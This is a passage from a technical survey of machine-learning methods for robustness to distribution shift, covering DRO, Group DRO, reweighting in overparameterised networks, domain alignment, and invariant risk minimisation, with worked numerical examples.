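Researchers often describe this as a game. An imaginary adversary picks the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ with the highest loss, and the learner picks parameters $\theta$ to keep that loss low.

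One common choice of $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution within a given f-divergence of the training distribution. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, the condition is

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)\right]\le\delta$$

With $f(t)=t\log t$, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ratio $q/p$ is again an importance weight, so the adversary is choosing weights, which must be non-negative, average 1 and not vary too much. On a finite training set, these are weights on the existing examples.

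The computer does not have to search through all possible weights. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst-case loss equals the minimum over a single number $\lambda>0$ of

$$\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]+\lambda\delta$$

This is a special case of a formula that *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses to train language models on people's preferences.

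*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren, 2020) uses a softer version that penalises uneven weights instead of setting a fixed limit on how uneven they can be. The worst-case weight on an example with loss $L_i$ is then proportional to $e^{\beta L_i}$. At $\beta=1$, an example whose loss is 2 higher than another's gets about 7 times the weight, and at $\beta=2$ about 55 times. Recomputing every loss at every step would be slow, so the algorithm stores the latest loss for each example and samples training batches using weights computed from the stored losses. This resembles hard-example mining, an older heuristic that trains a network more often on examples it gets wrong. Fidon and colleagues prove that for a wide enough network and a small enough learning rate, the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient of the worst-case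 loss is nearly zero. The proof covers optimisation on the training data, not accuracy on new data.

Reweighting a training set adds no new inputs to it, whereas a Wasserstein set does include new inputs. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A ball around the training data therefore includes slightly altered images or measurements. Le and colleagues keep each label fixed while its input moves. In the limiting case of order infinity, no input may move by more than $\varepsilon$, and the worst-case loss becomes

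$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(f(x+v),y)\Big]$$

This is the objective of adversarial training. Each training step searches for a small change $v$ to each input that raises the loss, usually by following the gradient with respect to the input, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. For a linear classifier, the worst change is easy to find. If every feature may move by up to $\varepsilon$, this change lowers the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the parameters. With 1,000 features, parameters of size 0.01 and $\varepsilon=0.03$, the margin drops by 0.3, even though each feature has barely changed.

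For lower orders, $\varepsilon$ limits an average, so the adversary can leave some inputs alone and move others farther. Le and colleagues attacked an image classifier that was right on 84.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. With $\varepsilon$ held fixed, the strongest attacks they tried reduced its accuracy to 55.5% at order infinity, 25.2% at order 2 and 12.9% at order 1. They also prove that, for any positive $\varepsilon$, there are data and two classifiers for which the one that fails almost everywhere has a lower worst-case cross-entropy than the one that withstands every permitted change.

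Small changes to each input can reasonably model tampering or measurement noise, but a new hospital scanner may alter every image substantially. A ball around each original image that is large enough to include the new scanner's version would also include many images that no scanner could produce.

### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, restrict $\mathcal{Q}$ using knowledge of what is likely to go wrong. One task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where waterbirds usually appear against water. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Sagawa and colleagues divide the photographs into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

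Group DRO takes $\mathcal{Q}$ to be the set of all mixtures of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The worst-case loss is therefore the loss on the worst group. The developer has to know the group of each training example, but the finished model can be used without group labels.

Training alternates between the group weights and the model. Write $g_k^{(t)}$ for the weight on group $k$ after step $t$, and $\hat R_k$ for the average training loss in that group. The weights follow the rule

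$$g_k^{(t)}\ \propto\ g_k^{(t-1)}\exp\!\big(\nu\,\hat R_k(f^{(t-1)})\big)$$

after which the algorithm rescales them to add up to 1 and takes a gradient step on the reweighted loss. The number $\nu$ sets how fast weight moves to the groups with high losses. In the one-constant example, take $\nu=1$, start from weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and refit the constant completely after each update. The weight on the smaller group rises from 0.10 to 0.20, 0.31 and then 0.40, and the constant follows it towards 0.5. The real algorithm takes only a small step each time. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that its average solution approaches the best worst-case loss at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. It takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training.

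Equal weights reached the same constant as Group DRO because the two groups were equally easy to fit. Suppose instead that the answers in the smaller group scatter around 1 with a variance of 0.2, so its loss is $(1-c)^2+0.2$. The minimax constant is now 0.6, with a loss of 0.36 in both groups, whereas equal weights still give 0.5, with losses of 0.25 and 0.45. But Group DRO can handle noisy groups badly. If the variance is 1 or more, the minimax constant is 1, and the model ignores 90% of cases to fit a group whose loss is mostly noise.

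For convex losses, the Group DRO solution always minimises a weighted loss for some set of fixed weights, although finding those weights means solving the Group DRO problem first. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.

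A low training loss on the worst group does not guarantee a low loss on new cases from that group. Small groups overfit more, so Sagawa and colleagues propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_k$ is the number of training examples in group $k$. This term is ten times as large for a group of 100 examples as for a group of 10,000. The developer chooses $C$ on validation data.

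### When DRO returns the ordinary classifier

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, for classification, DRO over an f-divergence set tends to produce the classifier that is best for the training distribution.

Their Theorem 1 shows that, under the zero–one loss, whichever of two classifiers has the lower error rate on the training distribution also has the lower worst-case error rate, unless the worst case is 100% for both. The adversary can raise the error rate only by moving weight from cases the classifier gets right to cases it gets wrong, so the size of the increase depends on how many cases are wrong, not which ones. With a Kullback–Leibler limit of $\delta=0.5$, any classifier with a 5% error rate has a worst-case rate of about 38%, and any with a 10% error rate has a worst-case rate of just under 50%.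 As with conditional value at risk, a developer who uses this worst-case rate to choose between models will choose the one with the lowest ordinary error rate.

Theorem 2, which covers surrogate losses, assumes that the model can be any function, that the developer knows the training distribution exactly, and that the loss is classification-calibrated and treats all classes alike. At least one solution of the DRO problem then makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest possible error rate on $P$. Other solutions can differ from that classifier only on inputs that the adversary gives no weight.

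Theorem 3 applies to any model with a single real-valued output, including a neural network, without assuming an unlimited model or unlimited data. Ordinary ERM with a steeper loss could converge to any point where DRO training converges. One loss is steeper than another if its slope equals the other's slope times a factor that never falls as the loss grows. For instance, the exponential loss is steeper than two-class cross-entropy. Under mild conditions, which always hold for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the steeper version of a convex, margin-based, classification-calibrated loss is still convex and classification-calibrated. DRO is then equivalent to ERM with a surrogate loss that is more sensitive to outliers.

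This last result is weaker than the other two. Two surrogates can lead to different classifiers when the model is limited or data are scarce, so DRO may not return the same classifier as ERM. In tests with linear models by Hu and colleagues, DRO had a higher average error rate than ERM on all eight data sets. The increase was only 0.1 points on one data set but 5.6 points on a set of satellite images, where the error rate rose from 25.2% to 30.8%. Hu and colleagues suspect that outliers were the cause.

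They trace the problem to two causes. The first is the mismatch between the surrogate loss used in training and the zero–one loss that matters in use, since robustness in the surrogate need not carry over to the error rate. Regression usually has no such mismatch, and DRO can change the answer there, as it did for the constant. The second is that the set is too flexible. The adversary can weight every example separately, so it puts more weight on whatever has a high loss.

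Their remedy is to tie the weights together. The developer sorts the data into categories, perhaps by the time or place of collection, and assumes that only the frequencies of the categories will change. For one type of divergence and a fairly small $\delta$, the worst-case risk is then

$$R(\theta)+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\big(R_z(\theta)-R(\theta)\big)^2}$$

where $R_z$ is the risk within category $z$ and $p(z)$ is that category's share of the training data. Consider two classifiers that each make 10% errors. One is wrong on 10% of cases in every category. The other is always right in a category with 90% of the data and always wrong in a category with the remaining 10%. Unstructured DRO rates them equally. With $\delta=0.5$, the structured version gives them worst-case error rates of 10% and 31%.

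Hu and colleagues tested the structured version against changes in class frequency. It reduced the worst-case error rate on seven of the eight data sets and made no real difference on the eighth, a set of satellite images. On a letter-recognition task, the worst-case rate fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, but the ordinary error rate rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. The tests used the same kind of shift that the training had prepared for, so they don't show what happens if the developer picks the wrong categories.

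### When the weights stop mattering

Group DRO already has a structured set, but it can still fail when the model is overparameterised, meaning that it has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. A model that does so has zero loss in every group, so it minimises the average loss, the worst-group loss and every reweighted loss at once. In the example of the constant, one more parameter is enough. If the prediction is $c+ds$, with $s=0$ in the larger group and $s=1$ in the smaller, then $c=0$ and $d=1$ fit both groups whatever their weights.

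A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and these fits behave differently on new cases. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, under certain conditions, reweighting the training examples does not steer training towards a better fit. The result covers any method that assigns weights to the examples at each step and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, including importance weighting, Group DRO and DRO over f-divergence sets.

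The argument is simplest for a linear model $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$ with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Write $q_i^{(t)}$ for the weight on example $i$ at step $t$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Each step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}\big(f^{(t)}(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

1. Each example changes the parameters by a multiple of its own input $x_i$. The weight affects the size of the multiple but not its direction.
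2. The total change since the start of training is therefore always a combination of $x_1,\dots,x_n$, or, in the language of linear algebra, it stays in their span.
3. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination gives the right answer on all $n$ examples, because there are $n$ equations for $n$ unknown coefficients.
4. So if the training error goes to zero, the parameters must converge to the starting point plus that combination. The weights affect only the route and the speed.

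For instance, suppose the input $(1,0,0)$ has target 1 and the input $(1,1,0)$ has target −1. The parameters $(1,-2,0)$ and $(1,-2,5)$ both fit these examples exactly. Training that starts from zero can't change the third parameter, so it ends at $(1,-2,0)$, even if the second example counts a hundred times as much as the first.

Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with six MNIST images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters separately by ERM, importance weighting and Group DRO. The training loss went to zero each time, and the differences between the three sets of parameters also went to zero.

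The theorem for neural networks needs more assumptions. The layers must be very wide, the learning rate must be small, the network must start from a particular random initialisation, and the example weights must converge to positive values. The network then behaves almost like a linear model throughout training. After long training with squared loss, the difference between its output on a new input and that of an ERM network shrinks towards zero as the width grows.

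With cross-entropy, the parameters never settle, because a larger margin always lowers the loss. In a linear model they grow without limit, while their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training example as far from the boundary as possible. Wang and colleagues explain that weighting the examples can't change this limiting direction, because giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and duplicates don't move the maximum-margin boundary. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to weights that change during training, but not to unregularised networks, where the linear approximation breaks down as the parameters grow.

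L2 regularisation (weight decay) makes the final model depend on the example weights, but a mild penalty changes little. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a wide network still reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In the six-image test, all three methods reached the same solution with a penalty strength of 0.1. With a strength of 10, the solutions differed and the training loss no longer reached zero.

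How far these theorems apply to real networks is uncertain. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that very wide networks of this type are in a "lazy" regime, in which training hardly changes the network's features, and that the results might not transfer to networks that learn new features. The requirement of zero training error matters more in practice, because a developer can check it. A model that is too small to fit its data does not meet it. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies one such case, in which developers retrain only the last layer of a network and the data are not separable, so the choice of example weights still affects the result. The argument also fails if the developer discards examples from the larger groups, because the model no longer has to fit them. Wang and colleagues found this undersampling to be a strong baseline. The theorems also do not cover adversarial training, which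 changes the inputs and not only their weights.

### Keeping the weights effective

Wang and colleagues blame the shape of cross-entropy for the failure of weights in overparameterised classifiers. Once an example has a large margin $z$, its cross-entropy is close to $e^{-z}$. Multiplying this by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\log w)}$$

so a weight of 1,000 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 6.9. As training continues and the margins grow without limit, a fixed reduction of 6.9 matters less and less.

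They propose a loss whose tail falls more slowly. For chosen numbers $\alpha>0$ and $\beta$, it is

$$\ell_{\alpha,\beta}(z)=\begin{cases}\ell_{\text{left}}(z) & z<\beta\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{[z-(\beta-1)]^{\alpha}} & z\ge\beta\end{cases}$$

where $\ell_{\text{left}}$ can be an ordinary loss such as a scaled cross-entropy, as long as the whole curve is convex, decreasing and smooth at the join. A weight on this polynomially-tailed loss rescales the margin instead of subtracting from it, so its effect doesn't fade. Wang and colleagues prove that, on linearly separable data, the direction of a linear classifier converges to the one that minimises $\sum_i w_i/(z_i\cdot\theta)^{\alpha}$, where $z_i=y_ix_i$ and $\theta$ has length 1. Take two examples for which the vectors $z_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular, set $\alpha=1$, and give one example a weight of 8 and the other a weight of 1. The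 heavier example ends up with twice the margin. Cross-entropy would give them equal margins.

The margin ratio is thus the cube root of the weight ratio. Wang and colleagues' main guarantee covers two classes in separate clusters, with many more features than examples, $\tau$ times as many training examples in one class as in the other, and balanced test data. They prove that a weight near $\tau^3$ on the smaller class brings the test error to zero as the problem grows, if the clusters are far enough apart. The usual importance weight would be $\tau$. The maximum-margin classifier, and therefore weighted cross-entropy, has a test error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe.

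Neural networks violate the assumptions of this theory, so Wang and colleagues also tested the loss on networks that fitted their training data perfectly. On photographs with ten cats for every dog, and on a small set of celebrity faces, the weighted polynomially-tailed loss was more accurate than weighted cross-entropy, by up to nine percentage points. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 increased the gain. The new loss was not clearly better than other losses for unbalanced data. On the cats and dogs, the vector-scaling loss scored 58.6% with settings from its published range, but a wider search for settings raised its score by ten points, two points above the polynomially-tailed loss. The vector-scaling loss rescales the network's output separately for each class, and the effect of this rescaling also lasts through long training. Some other methods add a constant to each class's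 output, and the effect of that fades, as it does when cross-entropy is weighted.

A developer can also keep the usual loss and prevent the model from fitting every training example. Some training error then remains, which can fall on the small groups under ERM but not under Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO did no better than ERM on the worst group of the celebrity-face data until they made the L2 penalty a thousand times stronger than its default.

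Stopping training early works in a similar way, because the weights can affect the model during training even where they can't affect the final solution. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) gives a simplified model of this early effect. Choosing when to stop requires validation data with enough examples from the small groups. According to Zhai and colleagues, early stopping helps on some easy tasks but has not significantly improved on ERM in real applications.

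### What a bound for the deployment distribution adds

Most guarantees for DRO cover either performance on the training distribution or the worst case in the chosen set. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, instead bound the excess loss under the distribution that the system actually meets, compared with the best decision for that distribution. Let $d$ be the Wasserstein distance of order 1 between $P$ and $Q$, $r$ the radius of the DRO set, and $L$ the fastest rate at which any decision's loss can change as the data move. The parts of the bounds that depend on the shift and the radius are

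$$\text{ERM: }\ L\,d\qquad\qquad\text{DRO: }\ L\max(d-r,0)+\Lambda_r$$

Here $\Lambda_r$ is the maximum increase in the loss of the best decision for $P$ within the radius $r$. A larger $r$ covers more of the shift but increases $\Lambda_r$. For example, if $L=10$, $d=1$ and that decision's loss rises by at most 4 per unit of distance, setting $r=1$ reduces the term from 10 to 4.

A smaller bound does not prove that DRO performs better. With unlimited data, ERM finds the best decision for $P$. That decision also satisfies the DRO inequality, because its loss rises by at most $\Lambda_r$ inside the ball and by at most $L$ per unit of distance beyond it. DRO guarantees the smallest worst-case loss within its set, which helps if the real shift is close to the worst case. The constant of 0.5 had this advantage when the smaller group grew beyond 30%.

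DRO can give the same answer as ERM, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. The decision is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, the loss is $|1-xz|$, and $z$ is always 1 in the training data. ERM gives $x=1$, and so does DRO with any radius below 1. In robust satisficing, a related method, the developer sets an acceptable loss, and the method minimises how fast the expected loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the training data. With an acceptable loss of 0.6, it gives $x=0.4$.

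| Value of $z$ in use | Loss of ERM and DRO ($x=1$) | Loss of robust satisficing ($x=0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 (no change) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Whether the cautious decision does better depends on which way $z$ moves, and the training data contain no information about that. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the developer knows something about the shift. Their bounds favour DRO, with the radius set to the size of the shift, if the developer knows that size but not the direction. They favour robust satisficing if the developer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

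They apply this to a network of warehouses whose planner expects demand to rise by an uncertain amount. Both robust methods order more stock at the start and so rely less on later transfers and emergency orders. When early stock was cheap and the planner had greatly underestimated the rise in demand, robust satisficing had a lower total cost than DRO. Its advantage shrank as early stock became more expensive, and DRO was eventually cheaper when the planner had overestimated the rise.

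## Theory: losses that favour stable features or limit sensitivity

Importance weighting and DRO change how much each training case counts. Some other losses steer the model towards relying on features whose relation to the label is the same in different places. Others limit how much the output can change when the input changes slightly.

### Why ordinary training picks the wrong feature

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a small data set called Coloured MNIST, in which a spurious feature predicts the label better than the real one does. They started with grey images of handwritten digits and gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other. They then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a classifier that reads every digit perfectly is right on only 75% of images. Finally, they coloured each image red or green. How often the colour agrees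 with the label depends on the environment, the usual name for a single source of data such as a hospital, a camera or a year.

| Environment | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 80% | 75% |
| Training 2 | 90% | 75% |
| Test | 10% | 75% |

Across the two training environments, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. When colour and shape point to different labels, colour is right about 65% of the time. Among rules based on colour and shape, the one with the lowest training error therefore follows colour on every image. It is right on 85% of training images but would be right on only 10% of test images. A neural network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained by ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment. It probably exceeded 85% in training by memorising some of the flipped labels. A network that saw only grey images scored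 about 73% in both training and test.

Without the label noise, shape would predict every label, and a network could reach zero training error only by recognising the digits or memorising the images.

Reweighting the two environments doesn't help, because colour is the better predictor in both. Group DRO could help if the developer divided the images into four groups by colour and label, since colour doesn't predict the label when those groups have equal weight. But the developer would have to know that colour is the problem. The methods below are meant for developers who know only which environment each example came from.

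In the training data, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. This difference is a clue that shape is the more stable feature, but shuffling the environments together, which is standard practice, removes it. The makers of MNIST did something similar when they mixed digits from different writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other.

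### Making features look alike across environments

A network can be split into a part $\Phi$ that turns an input $x$ into features and a final classifier $w$, so that the prediction is $w(\Phi(x))$. One idea is to look for features that have the same distribution in every environment. In the usual setting, called domain adaptation, the developer has labelled data from a source environment $S$ and unlabelled data from a target environment $T$, where the system will operate.

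CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares the covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$ of the features in the two environments. It adds the sum of the squared differences between their entries to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ R_S(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\,\|C_S(\Phi)-C_T(\Phi)\|_F^2$$

Domain-adversarial training uses a second network, the discriminator $D$, which tries to work out from the features which environment a case came from. If $L_D$ is the discriminator's loss, the objective is

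$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \max_{D}\ R_S(w\circ\Phi)-\lambda\,L_D(\Phi)$$

Training adjusts $D$ to lower $L_D$ and adjusts $\Phi$ to raise it, ideally until the discriminator can only guess.

The usual justification is a bound that Shai Ben-David and others published in 2007:

$$\mathrm{err}_T(w\circ\Phi)\ \le\ \mathrm{err}_S(w\circ\Phi)+\mathrm{dist}\big(\Phi(X_S),\Phi(X_T)\big)+e^*(\Phi)$$

The last term on the right is the lowest total error over the two environments that any single classifier can reach with these features. Training can reduce the first two terms. The third depends on target labels, which the developer doesn't have. It also depends on $\Phi$, though people often treat it as a constant. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that it may rise while training reduces the other two.

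In an example adapted from Arjovsky and colleagues, half the patients in the source are ill, compared with 90% in the target, and nothing else differs.

| Features | Source error | Distance | $e^*(\Phi)$ | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the label, not aligned | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Aligned, still perfect on the source | 0 | 0 | at least 0.4 | at least 0.4 | at least 0.4 |

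With aligned features, the classifier labels the same share of patients ill in the source and the target. If it is perfect on the source, that share is one half, so its accuracy on the target is at most 60%. (The paper gives 20%, which looks like a slip.) A classifier without alignment would have been right every time. Alignment has moved the 0.4 from a term the developer can measure to one the developer can't.

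Giving up some accuracy on the source doesn't remove the problem. If the classifier calls a share $p$ of patients ill in both places, its error is at least $|p-0.5|$ in the source and at least $|p-0.9|$ in the target, so the two errors add up to at least 0.4 for any $p$. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound of this kind for methods that align features, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that, when label frequencies differ, better alignment means higher joint error. Developers can run into this during training. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes experiments on three sets of digit images in which accuracy on the target rose quickly and then fell, even though accuracy on the source kept improving.

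Alignment can also miss a spurious feature. In Coloured MNIST, about half the images are red in every environment, so colour is already aligned. If the pooled training data are the source and the test environment is the target, $e^*$ is 0.95 for colour and 0.5 for shape, but calculating these values requires test labels.

A stricter variant aligns the features separately within each label. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, this could in principle solve Coloured MNIST, because the distribution of colours within a label changes between the training environments. It goes wrong when the mix of digits changes too. If one environment has more sevens than the other, the distribution of shapes within the label for 5 to 9 also differs, so the penalty discourages the network from using shape, even though a seven has the same label in both.

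### One classifier that is best everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, leaves the distribution of the features free and asks for a stable relation between features and label. Arjovsky and colleagues look for features on which a single final classifier is the best possible one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

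Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, so this is very hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the final classifier as multiplication by 1 and penalises any environment whose loss would fall if that multiplier moved:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

We can illustrate the penalty on Coloured MNIST by coding labels, colours and shapes as $+1$ or $-1$ and using squared loss. On the pooled data, the best prediction from colour alone is 0.7 times the colour, and the best from shape alone is 0.5 times the shape.

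| Prediction | Loss in training 1 | Loss in training 2 | Slope in training 1 | Slope in training 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Colour has the lower loss in both environments, so ERM selects it. But a smaller multiplier would reduce colour's loss in the first environment, where colour is less reliable, and a larger one would reduce it in the second. The total for colour is $1.02+0.039\lambda$, compared with 1.50 for shape, so shape has the lower total once $\lambda$ exceeds about 12. A real network can also blend the two features, which complicates the comparison.

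With IRMv1, Arjovsky and colleagues' network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test environment, nearly 17 points lower in training and about 50 points higher in the test than without the penalty. *Fishr* (2021), a paper on a related penalty, lists the tuned settings, which came from a random search over 50 trials and included a penalty weight of about 91,000 after a warm-up of 190 steps.

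Risk extrapolation, or REx, is a simpler relative of IRM. As Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe it, REx penalises the variance of the risks across environments:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}R_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R_e(f)\big)$$

Here $E$ is the number of training environments. In the example, the losses for colour are 0.65 and 0.37, with a variance of about 0.02, and those for shape are equal. Shape again has the lower total once the weight exceeds about 12. But REx makes a stronger assumption than IRM. If one hospital's labels are noisier than another's, even the ideal predictor has a higher loss there, and REx penalises it for the difference. IRM allows the amount of noise to vary as long as the average label for given features stays the same.

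The practical penalty, IRMv1, is also weaker than the original constraint, since it tests only whether rescaling the output would lower the loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tried versions of Coloured MNIST in which colour was the stable feature and shape the unstable one, and IRMv1's failures were easier to see there.

### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in a linear setting, a predictor that is invariant across enough sufficiently varied training environments is invariant across all of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues work out exactly how many environments "enough" is in a model of classification. Each case has some stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and $d_e$ environmental features, whose averages and spread vary from one environment to the next. Within each class, every feature follows a bell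 curve. The developer has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments but sees only a mixture of the features. If that mixture is linear, then, barring coincidences, the best solution to the IRM problem ignores the environmental features if and only if

$$E>d_e$$

An example with two hospitals and two environmental features shows what goes wrong below that number. The table gives each feature's average among ill patients. The average among healthy patients has the opposite sign, and each feature has a standard deviation of 1.

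| | Feature A | Feature B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 (training) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Hospital 2 (training) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Hospital 3 (later use) | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Neither feature is stable, but their sum is related to illness in exactly the same way in both training hospitals, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. If both classes are equally common, a classifier based on the sum misclassifies about 0.2% of patients there, while one based on a truly stable feature with an average of 1 would misclassify 16%. The IRM objective therefore favours the sum. At hospital 3, the classifier based on the sum misclassifies 99.8% of patients. If the training data had included hospital 3, no combination of A and B would have satisfied the constraint.

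Coloured MNIST meets this requirement on the number of environments, since it has two training environments and one obvious environmental feature. Most applications won't meet it, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than there are training environments available.

The result for non-linear mixtures is worse, because having more training environments offers no protection. The proof constructs a model that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training environments and behaves like the ERM solution everywhere else. In one example with 1,000 environmental features, this model differs from one that always uses only the stable features on at most 3 in 100 trillion training inputs. The IRMv1 penalty is therefore almost zero, and no realistic sample would reveal the difference. In an environment far enough from the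 training ones, the model matches ERM on nearly every input, and if the correlations reverse strongly enough, it errs on about 97% of cases or more. This proves that such a model exists and that the penalty doesn't exclude it, but not that gradient descent would find it. On Coloured MNIST, gradient descent did not. The theorems also apply to REx and several similar losses.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask when any method could separate stable features from spurious ones. They use a linear model with Gaussian data, in which $k$ of $d$ input dimensions are stable. If the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the stable ones. Their sufficient condition for success requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, the same count as $E>d_e$, and these must differ from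 each other in every spurious direction. Fewer can suffice if the spurious features vary in a simpler pattern.

Variety matters more than the bare number of environments. Let $\gamma$ measure how far apart the environments are in their spurious correlations. When those differences cover all the spurious directions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}$$

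Doubling $\gamma$ cuts the requirement to a quarter. Doubling the number of environments without making them more varied halves the examples needed from each, so the total stays the same. More varied data also help ordinary training (ERM). In Zhou and colleagues' runs on Coloured MNIST, greater variety raised worst-group accuracy by 23 points with IRM and 22 points with ERM.

Even with enough data, finding the stable direction may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems, some with only two environments, in which an exhaustive search finds it from a moderate number of examples but no fast algorithm can. The proof assumes that a certain search problem is hard. Related results in complexity theory make this assumption plausible, but Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it follows from them. In their tests on artificial data, mostly with 4 stable features among 20, the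 best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. Exhaustive search is practical at that size because there are only 4,845 ways to choose 4 features out of 20, but it is impractical for choosing 10 out of 1,000, which can be done in about $10^{23}$ ways.

This is a worst case, and many problems have structure that makes them easier. A developer can check for one kind by computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment. In Coloured MNIST, that correlation varies from 0.6 to 0.8 for colour and stays at 0.5 for shape, so this check would identify colour as the unstable feature. If no feature's correlation varies much, Zhou and colleagues advise collecting data from more varied environments before trying another algorithm.

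A developer who won't assume anything about stable features can treat environments as random draws from a larger population of environments. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, bound the average risk in new environments on this basis, for losses between 0 and 1. One term of the bound is

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training environments and the bound holds with confidence $1-2\delta$. With five hospitals and 90% confidence, this term alone is 1.8, which is larger than the largest possible loss, and data from more patients at the same hospitals would not reduce it. Getting it down to 0.1 takes about 1,700 hospitals. Like most such bounds, it is pessimistic. It does support a practical rule, which is to choose the strength of regularisation by holding out whole environments instead of random cases. ERM already achieves the rate in this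 bound, and a new loss that claims to improve on it would probably have to add assumptions about how the data arise.

### Using the order of the data instead of environment labels

Environment labels are often missing, and conditions may change gradually rather than in distinct blocks. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) needs only the order in which the examples were collected. It aims to learn features in which a detector of distribution shift would find no change.

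The detector measures how far each new example lies from its nearest neighbour in feature space, and ranks that distance among those of the examples up to that point. If conditions never change, every rank is equally likely. The detector then works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, at fair odds, that some ranks will turn up more often than others. While conditions stay the same, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. When they change, the money can grow quickly. Training adds a smoothed version of the gambler's money after each example, $\tilde S_t$, to the ordinary loss:

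$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(w(\Phi(x_t)),y_t\big)+\frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde S_t$$

Majumdar illustrates this with a simulated robot that learns from demonstrations at a table whose colour changes slightly from one third of the data to the next. Features learned by ERM encode the colour, and the detector reacts to each change. Features that hide the changes from the detector can't depend much on colour, so the robot should also work at a table of a very different colour.

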